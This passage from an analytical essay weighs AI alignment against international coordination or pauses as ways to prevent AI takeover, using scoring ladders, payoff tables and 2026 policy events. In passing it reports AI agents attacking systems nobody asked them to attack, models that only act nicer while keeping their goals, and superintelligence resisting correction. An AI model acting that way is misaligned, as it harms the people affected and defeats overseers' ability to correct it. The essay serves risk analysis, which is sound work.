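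He thought this would probably do more harm than good. Governments have failed to close tax havens, although most of them want the revenue, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain much more than a tax haven does. Making every country comply for many decades might therefore take a world government with intrusive surveillance. Meanwhile, people would go without the cures and wealth that AI could bring, and after a few centuries they might see no reason ever to lift the ban.

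One critic replied that states would rather abandon a pause than accept totalitarian rule, and that most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause comes from the shorter pauses that might result. Another wanted permanent restrictions that allowed any system experts had shown to be safe, just as governments could ban nuclear tests but allow laboratory work for power stations. Barnett opposed a ban on the technology itself, but he did not object to good permanent rules and was unsure about brief pauses. Much of the argument was therefore about which policy people meant, and a single probability that "a pause succeeds" would have hidden this.

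Some supporters of a long pause oppose a permanent one. *Deconfusing pauses* says a moratorium of years or decades could be very good, but that a permanent one would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would never achieve most of what it could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts more weight on people alive today. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In a passage quoted in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), he answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls this kind of case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

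Bostrom's comparison depends on counting the ordinary deaths of people now alive as a harm of delay. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a long future would accept a much longer wait. Delay can also make people less safe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the extra time to make the technology safe against longer exposure to other dangers that the technology might have removed.

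It is better to ask two separate questions about each route, mainly whether an AI takeover happens, and then whether the future is also good. Eli Lifland kept the two apart in his estimates. If losing the benefits of AI counted as failure, an indefinite ban would fail by definition. If those losses were ignored, a ban that kept the world poor for a thousand years would score as well as a safe superintelligence that cured cancer. How much credit to give the cases in between is a separate problem.

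### Dictators and luck

An AI that faithfully serves a dictator is a success for the alignment route as defined here, because it does what its user intends and no takeover has occurred while a human is in charge. Most people would still call this a disaster, and some would want to count it against alignment. They can, if they apply the same standard to coordination. By that standard, a police state that governments set up to enforce a ban is also a failure, even if it keeps dangerous AI from ever existing. Both outcomes belong under the second question.

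Humanity might also survive without alignment work or international coordination. AI progress might stall for scientific reasons, or powerful systems might turn out to be harmless without much effort from anyone. In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance of takeover by systems that humans build, and thought the figure would be about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, though he warned that "no effort" was not a very clear assumption. Taken at face value, his figures imply that humanity has an 85% chance of avoiding this kind of takeover, and would have about a 50% chance with no effort. All technical and political efforts together account for the difference of about 35 points.

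A judge in 2050 could see that no takeover had happened but often couldn't tell why. For example, governments might have kept a strict treaty for twenty years against a technology that would never have worked. So the definition of success shouldn't require a route to have caused the good outcome. To account for luck, estimators can give the chance of no takeover if nobody pursues either route, and then the chance with each route added. Subtracting one figure from another removes the luck, because all of them include it.

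### Event, date and judge

A definition that both routes could use might read as follows.

- Event: no AI system or group of systems has gained so much power that the world's major governments, acting together, could not stop it. Power that people knowingly and freely handed over does not count, unless those people would have refused had they understood the system's goals.
- Date: 31 December 2050.
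- Judge: a panel of nine people, appointed now and replaced as necessary. Supporters of each route choose three, and those six choose the rest. The panel decides by majority and publishes its reasons. If AI systems prevent it from meeting or speaking freely, the answer is that a takeover has happened.

The event combines Christiano's description of systems that nobody can stop with a test that Greenblatt suggested in his exchange with the Forecasting Research Institute, which is whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. The test is about power rather than deaths because AIs might gain control peacefully, for example by acquiring legal rights and then most of the world's wealth. The exception is needed because *AI 2040* ends with people deliberately handing control to AIs that they have good reason to trust. Without it, carrying out that plan successfully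 would count as a failure. The exception is the vaguest part of the definition, since a clever system might persuade people to hand over power that they would otherwise have kept.

The year 2050 is twelve years after Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world, and it leaves time for a ten-year deal to end and for something to follow it. A ban that began in 2027 and had a 5% chance of breaking down each year would have a 29% chance of still being in force at the end of 2050. In that case the danger might only have been postponed, so estimators should also state how much of their probability of success depends on a ban still being in force then. A forecast of "70%, of which 29 points depend on the ban" is a much weaker claim about the years after 2050 than "70%, and the dangerous systems have been running safely for a decade".

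A panel that includes both camps makes it harder for either to redefine success afterwards. It can't do much about the delay, as many of today's forecasters will have retired by 2050. A prediction market can't easily solve this problem either, because a trader who bets on takeover and wins will probably be unable to collect, so the price would tend to understate the risk.

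## How should partial success be counted?

The panel in 2050 would answer yes or no, but much of what either route achieves will lie between success and failure. A treaty might hold for ten years and then collapse, or a training method might work on one generation of systems and fail on the next. If forecasters estimate only the chance that a route "succeeds", each has to decide privately whether such results count, so two people who expect the same events can give very different numbers. A fairer method is to list each route's possible results from least to most successful and give each one a probability and a value.

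### A ladder for each route

The ladder for coordination could have four rungs.

| Rung | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Rival states or companies promptly warn one another of serious AI accidents |
| Delay of months | Dangerous AI arrives some months later than it would have done |
| Verified slowdown of years | It arrives years later, and each party can check that the others comply |
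| Lasting halt | A verified halt is still in force at the end of 2050 |

Alignment needs a second dimension, for how many developers use the method.

| The method works on | One developer uses it | All developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's systems | One company's current models behave as intended | All current models do, but the next generation may not |
| AI that helps with further research | One company can trust its AIs to do alignment research | Every leading company can |
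| Superintelligence | One company can build a safe superintelligence, but a rival may build an unsafe one | Nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence |

The six alignment outcomes have no single natural ranking. A method that works for superintelligence but stays inside one company could be worth more than a weaker method that everyone uses, if that company's AI could stop its rivals' systems. Forecasters don't have to agree on the ranking, as long as each states a value for every outcome.

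Each possible future should count once, at the highest rung that the route reaches by the end of 2050. If a company learns in 2028 how to trust AIs with alignment research, and with their help finds a method for aligning superintelligence in 2031, that future should count at the top rung and not also at the middle one.

### From rungs to a score

The value of a route is the sum, over all its outcomes, of probability times value:

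V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the list must include failure. The chance of avoiding takeover provides a common scale for the values. Let S₀ be that chance if nobody attempts the route, S₁ the chance after full success, and S the chance after some other outcome. The value of that outcome is

v = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

A failure that leaves things as they were scores 0, and full success scores 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% with no attempt (S₀), 60% with a two-year slowdown and 90% with a lasting halt (S₁). The slowdown then scores 0.25, because it adds 10 of the 40 percentage points that a lasting halt would add. Both routes must use the same S₀ and S₁, or a score of 1 for alignment might mean a much safer world than a score of 1 for coordination.

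Now suppose a forecaster groups the outcomes as follows.

| | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Coordination | 10% | 60% | 30% |

If a partial success is worth *w*, alignment scores 0.4 + 0.1*w* and coordination scores 0.1 + 0.6*w*. The scores are equal when 0.5*w* = 0.3, or *w* = 0.6.

| Value of a partial success | Alignment | Coordination |
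|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The forecaster's beliefs about what will happen are the same in every row. Asking for a yes-or-no estimate means choosing the first row or the last. Alignment leads by 40% to 10% if only full success counts, and coordination leads by 70% to 50% if any progress counts.

A partial success may also be worth more on one route than on the other. Someone might think that partly successful alignment is worth nothing, because the method fails on the most powerful system, which is the one that matters. The two routes would then tie if partly successful coordination had a value of 0.5. If partly successful alignment were as good as full success, partly successful coordination would need a value of 0.67 to tie.

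In practice, *w* is an average over several rungs, so it depends on how likely each one is. Suppose incident reports are worth 0.02, a delay of months 0.1 and a verified slowdown of years 0.6 (invented figures again). If coordination's 60% consists of 40 points for incident reports, 15 for a delay of months and 5 for a slowdown of years, *w* is about 0.09. If 50 of the 60 points are for a slowdown of years and 5 are for each of the lower rungs, *w* is 0.51. A forecast of a 60% chance of "some international agreement" is compatible with either value.

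Eli Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* put the chance of avoiding takeover at 25% in a race, 45% with a domestic slowdown, and 72% with an attempted international slowdown. If the race is worth 0 and the attempted international slowdown is worth 1, a rough calculation makes the domestic slowdown worth 20/47, or about 0.43, which is below the break-even point in the example. But the plans also differ in safety research, so 0.43 isn't the value of slowing down alone.

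### Agreements on the lowest rung

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which several states and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. They also promise to share information about incidents, but commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

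Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counts six states and ten companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are on both lists, so the Paris Call covers two of the strongest developers. But it belongs on the lowest rung because it has no shared risk limits, so nothing in it determines when a developer has to use the shutdown mechanism.

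The United States and China had taken a similar step in September. After a summit in Washington that produced no major breakthroughs, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November (Wu, *China and the US agree*, 2026). The White House's statement used the term "SI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term isn't evidence that the two governments have agreed on anything about systems that outperform humans. In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

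Amodei welcomed the channel, and it involves the two states that matter most. Its main benefit might be making a later agreement easier. A forecaster should count that benefit by raising the probabilities of the higher rungs. Giving the channel itself a high value as well would count it twice.

### Six weeks or three days

A company can also slow down alone. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months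 apart.

Lifland (2026) gives a very different figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay holds up one training run while research continues, so the company can presumably make up most of the lost time.

Both descriptions can be right. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, and Amodei was describing what Anthropic could lose by waiting. Lifland was estimating how much later the danger would arrive, which is what the coordination ladder measures. Scoring the delay by its announced length would overstate its effect 14 to 21 times. The delay doesn't reach the second rung, and it is hardly coordination, since no other company agreed to wait. Any benefit is more likely to come from what Anthropic's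 alignment researchers do with the six weeks.

A series of short waits could achieve more than one long delay, because each wait slows a step in the process of AI improving AI. As an experiment, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland compares this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would like the law to require.

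| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row is based on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Such a wait would reach the rung for a delay of months. Lifland considers a delay of that length helpful but far too short, because he thinks getting the risk very low would take many years.

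Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is close to worthless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first call for a slowdown to braking to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that he should have said 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. If he is right, every rung of the coordination ladder except the highest is worth almost nothing. The lower rungs are worth more if slowing down improves the chance of noticing the danger in time.

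### Passing the test

On the alignment ladder, it can be hard to tell which rung a method has reached. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Other training carried over to new situations better. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

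Someone who had seen only the first method's test scores might have put it on the lowest rung, even though it had not clearly reached that rung. Forecasters should therefore credit a method for its results on cases unlike those in its training. Even good results on such cases with today's models are weak evidence about superintelligence, which might behave differently once it could resist correction.

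### Outcomes worse than no attempt

An attempt can also do harm. If an outcome leaves humanity less likely to avoid takeover than if nobody had tried, S is lower than S₀ and the outcome has a negative value.

In 2023 Nora Belrose, who researches the internal workings of AI models, argued that a pause would probably backfire. Belrose thought a global pause was very unlikely, so a few countries would pause and the work would move elsewhere. Alignment research would stall during the pause because it depends on having capable models to study. Researchers had no such models before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Belrose thought their theories from that time had turned out to be of very little use. Like Barnett, Belrose expected a sudden jump in capabilities once the pause ended.

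Belrose also opposed a global pause even if it worked. In the debate that followed, Belrose put the chance that such a pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30–40%, and the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at only 1–2%. By those estimates, a pause might slightly reduce the risk of AI takeover but still make the future much worse overall.

One critic replied that the idea was to restrict dangerous systems while states negotiated lasting rules, and that nobody was proposing to pause and then lift every limit. The lasting rules would allow systems that developers could show to be safe. The critic added that treaties fail in different ways, and could think of few that had backfired. If most failed treaties achieve nothing, most failures of coordination should score about 0, and only a few should score lower.

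The danger from secret projects depends on how fast they could catch up. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had paused in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The estimate has a range of 5 to 14 months, so the first project might need 1.4 to 3.9 years. Progress might also slow during a pause, or AI might speed it up.

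A three-year pause that failed to stop a secret AI project could end with the least careful developer in the lead. The treaty banning biological weapons, for example, had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for many years despite it.

### Objections to the *AI 2040* deal

A deal that both sides kept could also have bad results. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises three main objections to the plan in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

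- The United States leads China in AI by perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, robots and much else. China may not believe that it needs a deal to avoid falling behind.
- The plan has no procedure for deciding which kinds of AI training to allow, apart from bargaining and threats between governments that can destroy each other's data centres. A state might carry out the threat for other reasons, for instance if its own economy depended less on AI. False alarms are also a risk. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.
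- Governments would be able to read most of what people asked AI systems to do. They might keep the monitoring and drop the plan's rules on privacy.

One of the scenario's authors answered that the plan would still be better than the status quo, and that the state falling behind would have more reason to want a deal. He agreed that governments could start with the plan and then turn to a more authoritarian version, but thought most of the alternatives carried a greater risk of surveillance.

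The objection about China lowers the probability that governments make the deal. The other objections mostly affect the deal's value, because they add outcomes in which it exists and one side uses it for blackmail or surveillance. Carlsmith describes another way a deal could weaken itself. International inspectors would need to know how a new system worked before approving it, and some of them might pass its secrets to a hidden project, which would shorten the time the other limits could hold.

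### False confidence

A partly effective alignment method can increase risk by making people more willing to release dangerous systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company without a good safety method has a 30% chance of releasing a powerful system, and that a release has a 50% chance of leading to takeover. The total risk of takeover is then 15%. Researchers then find a method that cuts the chance that a release leads to takeover to 25%. The method does so well in tests that the company is now 80% likely to release the system, so the total risk rises to 20% even though the system itself is safer.

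One of Belrose's critics similarly worried that the training methods Belrose counted as great progress in 2023 might only teach an AI to play a nicer character, without changing its goals. If so, the AI's better behaviour would make developers overconfident. The harm depends on how developers respond, so an estimate of alignment's value has to include a forecast of whether they would have waited without the method.

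### The case for limited restraint

Carlsmith accepts that restraint can do harm. He worries most that an international scheme would concentrate power, or that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. He still thinks that "limited or temporary success" could make a significant difference. He thinks the first years of a pause would be the most valuable for alignment research and the easiest to enforce. A large coalition that controlled AI chips could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He is much more doubtful about pauses that last decades.

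If he is right, the value of a delay rises quickly at first and then levels off, so a three-year slowdown might be worth more than half as much as a ten-year one. Häggström's metaphor implies that a slowdown has almost no value until development stops. Much of the disagreement about *w* therefore concerns how fast alignment researchers would progress in the extra time.

Carlsmith also gives a way to estimate the harm from delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If a safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight people now alive are given. A five-year delay that lowered the risk from 40% to 30% would gain ten points and lose about half a point if only humanity's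 survival counts, or nearly four if the deaths of present people count fully. Carlsmith thinks delay could easily meet this threshold for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

He would also prefer ongoing rules to a single pause that ends all at once. The rules would apply at every new level of capability and include a way to approve systems that meet the standard. They might reduce the danger of a sudden race, but they would need the international inspections that could leak secrets.

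The break-even example can include harmful outcomes. Suppose that a third of coordination's failures, or 10% of all cases, are weak pauses with a value of −0.5. Coordination's score falls by 0.05, and a partial success now has to be worth 0.7 for the two routes to tie. Suppose also that in 20% of all cases alignment fails and false confidence does as much damage as a weak pause. Alignment's score falls by 0.1, and the break-even value drops to 0.5. A forecaster who counted the harm from weak pauses but not from false confidence would set the break-even value too high.

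## How much effort, and by whom, should each estimate assume?

Every probability in the break-even example also depends on how hard people try. A forecaster who gives coordination a 10% chance of full success may be assuming that diplomats carry on as they are, or that two presidents make an AI treaty their main goal. Estimators therefore need a third quantity besides the total chance, which is based on the effort people will actually make, and the marginal gain from some extra effort. This third quantity is the chance with a serious attempt, meaning the probability that a route prevents takeover if particular governments, companies or funders make a large, specified effort.

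If *q* is the chance that people make a serious attempt, *s* the chance of success if they do and *r* the chance of success if they don't, the overall chance of success is *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*. The figures below are invented.

| | Chance of a serious attempt (*q*) | Success with one (*s*) | Success without one (*r*) | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 30% | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| Coordination | 10% | 60% | 2% | 7.8% |

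As things are going, alignment is nearly three times as likely to work as coordination (22% against 7.8%), but given a serious attempt, coordination is slightly ahead (60% against 50%). Someone who assumes a serious attempt at alignment but uses the current chance for coordination will compare 50% with 7.8%, which makes alignment look more than six times as promising. The opposite mismatch compares 22% with 60%. A grant that made a serious attempt one percentage point more likely would add 0.4 points to alignment's total chance of working or 0.58 points to coordination's. If that one-point increase cost the same for either, coordination would be the better use of the money.

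### Assuming effort on one route only

Katja Grace complained of a double standard in how ambitious people are willing to be, and the same double standard can affect their estimates. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the odds of overcoming AI's risks, including takeover, were good "if we act decisively and carefully". He also called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". His good odds assume a serious attempt, while his judgment about slowing down is largely a forecast of what states and companies will do. Yet by his own account, US policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation, so the country was not acting decisively on safety either.

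He did give reasons why a serious attempt at coordination would fail. He argued that if democratic countries stopped by agreement or by law, authoritarian ones would carry on, and he saw no meaningful way to enforce a deal on them. That argument can fairly be compared with his good odds, because in it he assumes a serious effort and still predicts failure.

Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown. He said he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He also wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, which is close to a description of marginal gain. He thought the same delay would have made little sense in 2023, when models were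 too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. An estimate of marginal gain therefore needs to specify a date as well as an amount.

The opposite mismatch appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance researchers. They judge alignment on the current course, writing that AI developers are not on track to solve it. But they call their agreement "technically sufficient" to hold back superintelligence if states implemented it today, while acknowledging that the political will doesn't exist. They come closer to a matched comparison when they discuss using AI to automate alignment research. They grant that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and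 were much more cautious than they are now, but think nobody should be very confident of it.

### What the draft agreement assumes

Under the draft, nobody could train a new model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

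The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would take 243 times that many operations today. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which would make a ban easier to check.

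How long a halt would last depends heavily on who takes part. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They want a halt that could last for decades, which would require nearly every country to join or be unable to compete. A forecaster asked about "a serious attempt at coordination" could have any of these in mind.

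"If implemented" also assumes that governments would keep paying for inspections, punishing violations and turning down profitable technology for years after signing. If they signed without much conviction, they might not do these things, and the same text would then achieve much less. Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding more demanding obligations as political will grows.

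### Three games and the missing will

In 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, suggested that the law should make AI companies use a fixed share of their computing power for safety research. The companies could let outside safety organisations use their models, or do the research themselves and publish all of it. Someone asked why AI research shouldn't stop everywhere, and whether anybody had carefully argued that a global stop was infeasible. Nobody in the exchange could point to such an argument.

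One commenter answered that feasibility can't be judged "in a vacuum". Congress and the states could abolish the electoral college by amending the US constitution, but that doesn't make it a realistic goal for somebody who wants it. The commenter then sorted the parties by the game they think they are playing:

- Stag hunt: each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.
- Prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual halt to a race.
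- Deadlock: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and both prefer a race to a mutual halt.

If all the parties see a stag hunt and know that the others do too, they can agree easily. If some see a prisoner's dilemma, the parties need a treaty strong enough to prevent secret cheating. Those who see a deadlock have no interest in a halt and would need some other incentive to agree to one. The commenter guessed that the US government saw a deadlock and that AI companies saw either a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, but had no idea which game China saw.

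*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as an example of how the same weapon can lead to different games. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that has them alone can take a great deal from its rival. If both countries have them, using them is closer to a stag hunt, because neither wants to start a war that would destroy both.

Beliefs about risk also change the game, as they did in Grace's example. In that example, a side that builds AI gains only what it takes from the other side. Suppose it also gains five units if there is no disaster. One side's expected payoffs are then as follows, with 0 for a mutual halt.

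| Chance of disaster | It races alone | Both race | Only the other side races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 1 | −10 | Deadlock |
| 40% | 4 | −2 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | −1 | −5 | −10 | Stag hunt |

So a government could move from deadlock to stag hunt just by coming to believe the danger is greater, without any change in its interests. Scher and colleagues expect something like this. They think world leaders who understood the risk would find the political will, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. A 10% risk isn't enough with the payoffs in the table, because they make a disaster no worse than losing the race. If a disaster were ten times as bad as losing the race, a 10% risk would turn the deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, and a risk above about 12% would make it a stag hunt.

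Besides beliefs, politics may be an obstacle. The commenter thought that a stop would wipe out trillions of dollars of value and might require military enforcement, and that voters would punish politicians for either. The questioner replied that people could keep using existing models, so voters might hardly notice the cost. Another participant expected visible job losses to create the will for an agreement, but perhaps too late.

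Willingness to coordinate has grown faster in companies than in governments. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (September 2026) that major developers had backed Amodei's call while policymakers were still struggling to agree. An estimate of the overall chance of coordination has to include a forecast of whether governments will follow. An estimate that assumes a serious attempt doesn't need that forecast, but it should specify which governments are trying and what they are willing to give up.

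### A method that nobody pays for

Alignment, too, can be "technically sufficient" but lack support. Researchers might find a method that keeps a superintelligent system safe, but developers might decide that its safety tax is too high. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers rules that would give companies a reason to use safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. Without such rules, a company that switched alone would fall a little over two years behind at the rate of progress Joe Carlsmith cites. Its closest rivals are usually only months away.

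We should compare the chance that the MIRI draft agreement would work if states adopted and enforced it with the chance that an alignment method would work if every relevant developer committed the resources it requires. Separately, we should compare the chance that states will adopt the agreement with the chance that developers will commit those resources. People who call alignment "solvable" and a treaty "unrealistic" have usually assumed that developers will commit the resources, but asked whether governments will adopt the treaty.

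The length of a slowdown is also a poor measure of effort. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a ten-year slowdown that began while AI was still weak, and in which developers made no sacrifices for safety, might reduce the risk much less than a better-planned one. A pause that achieved little could use up the political will for a later one.

Political support can increase work on either route, as Hubinger's proposal shows. Another participant suggested that, under this proposal, a company might use 60% of its computing power for customers, 15% for its own published safety research, 10% for outside safety researchers and 15% for everything else, including work on more capable models. The participant guessed that this might halve the pace of AI progress and at least double the computing power used for safety research inside companies.

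Whether that would be enough depends on a comparison that the commenter who described the three games put into a formula. Suppose that dangerous AI is *x* years away at the current pace and a reliable alignment method *y* years away. A policy multiplies the speed of AI progress by *c* and the speed of safety research by *s*, which here has nothing to do with the chance of success in the first table. The method arrives in time if

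*y*/*s* < *x*/*c*

Suppose researchers have 4 years (*x*) but need 10 (*y*), both invented figures. Halving the pace of AI development gives them eight years. If they also work twice as fast, they need only five. But if doubling their computing power makes them only 20% faster, they need about 8.3 years and finish slightly too late. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how much effort would be added and what it would achieve.

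Equal effort can mean equal spending, which suits a foundation with a fixed budget, or equal political sacrifice, which suits a government. A treaty might need only a small staff and still cost investors trillions of dollars. Alignment research might need tens of billions of dollars but very little sacrifice from voters. Estimators can use either standard, as long as they apply it to both alignment and coordination and say which they chose.

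### Good signs and causes

"The chance of avoiding takeover if states sign a treaty" can be a conditional or a causal estimate. The conditional estimate is the probability of avoiding takeover in cases where states sign. The causal estimate is the probability of avoiding takeover if someone got states to sign and the background circumstances stayed the same. The two can differ a great deal, because the circumstances that lead states to sign may also help prevent takeover in other ways.

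Suppose 20% of possible worlds have competent governments and companies. In those worlds, states sign a treaty half the time, and things end well 90% of the time. In the other 80%, states sign 5% of the time, and things end well 40% of the time. The treaty has no effect on how things end. The table shows each case as a share of all worlds.

| | States sign | Sign and end well | States don't sign | Don't sign and end well |
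|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent worlds (20%) | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Other worlds (80%) | 4% | 1.6% | 76% | 30.4% |
| All worlds | 14% | 10.6% | 86% | 39.4% |

Things end well in 10.6 of the 14 points where states sign, or 76%, and in 39.4 of the 86 points where they don't, or 46%. This 30-point difference arises because the treaty is a sign that the world is competent, not because the treaty does anything. If a lucky diplomat secured the treaty in a world chosen at random, the chance of a good outcome would be 50%, the same as without it.

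Now suppose the treaty does help in the less competent worlds, raising the chance of a good outcome there from 40% to 50%. The gap between the conditional estimates grows only from 30 points to 33, while the causal effect rises from zero to eight points. Anyone who mistook the conditional gap for the treaty's effect would overstate it about fourfold.

The same caution applies to Ryan Greenblatt's risk figures for different levels of political will. A world that reaches his Plan A may also have unusually careful companies, so moving our world to Plan A might lower the risk by less than the difference between his figures.

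The alignment route has a similar problem. If researchers find a reliable method early, that is evidence that alignment was fairly easy, and a careless developer might have succeeded in aligning its AI without the method. If companies accept a high safety tax, their managers are probably also careful about security and testing. Outcomes in these worlds would therefore make the method look better than it is.

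Forecasters can make a causal question easier to answer by imagining that an accident decides what happens. For a treaty, they might picture a close US Senate vote in which one senator's missed flight determines the result. For alignment, they might picture a donor tossing a coin to choose between two research grants. The accident shouldn't reveal anything else about the world. A treaty that passed so narrowly might also have weak support afterwards, and a causal estimate should include that weakness.

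### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In his January essay, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Pessimism about coordination can also be self-fulfilling. If funders expect no agreement, they won't pay for research on verification, and governments may then have no reliable way to check one another when they want a deal. One participant in the exchange over Hubinger's proposal claimed that hundreds of millions of dollars had gone to technical safety and at most a few million to campaigning for a pause, and that this split was based mostly on quick impressions of what was politically possible.

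In a stag hunt the effect can be large. In the row of the payoff table with a 60% chance of disaster, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back too is more than about 83%. If both sides believed a forecast of 70%, both would race, and the forecast would turn out too high. If both believed a forecast of 95%, both would hold back. A forecast of 0% would also come true if both believed it. Two forecasters could therefore publish opposite predictions, and whichever one the sides believed would look right.

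Governments have their own intelligence services and are unlikely to take a forecaster's word about a rival. Forecasts probably matter more to foundations, researchers and company staff, who decide earlier and with less information what is worth trying. Pessimism can also make coordination more likely, if a frightening forecast of a race persuades governments to negotiate.

Carlsmith has a different objection to giving up on coordination. Some opponents of slowing down admit that humanity might survive only by restraining AI development. His essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes their position in that case as "our plan is to die". A low estimate of the chance of agreement may be accurate and still be a bad reason not to try, since the value of trying depends on how much it would raise that chance.

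Forecasts of alignment also affect effort, but not always in the same direction. Despair might keep talented people out of the field, but as Grace observed, people in AI safety have often responded to technical difficulty by working harder. Optimism can reduce effort too, since developers who believe a 95% forecast of success may skip the work that justified it. Self-fulfilling forecasts are probably a bigger problem for coordination, because an agreement depends partly on what each side expects of the other, while expectations don't change how hard the technical problem is.

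An estimator can deal with this on both routes by reporting the chance of success at two or more fixed levels of effort and separately forecasting how much effort people will make. In the first table, coordination had a 60% chance with a serious attempt, a 2% chance without one, and a 10% chance of getting one. If a pessimistic report halved the chance of an attempt, the total chance would fall from 7.8% to 4.9%, but the 60% and the 2% would not change. The estimator should also say whether the forecast of effort accounts for the effect of publishing it.

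Decision-makers should leave their own choices out of that forecast. A small foundation can reasonably treat US policy as something to predict, but the president can't, because "the United States won't sign" is partly a prediction about what the president will do. Heads of the leading AI companies face a similar problem when they predict that companies won't stop. The president and these executives need a separate estimate for each choice open to them, with a forecast of how everyone else would respond.

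## How far does each route depend on the other?

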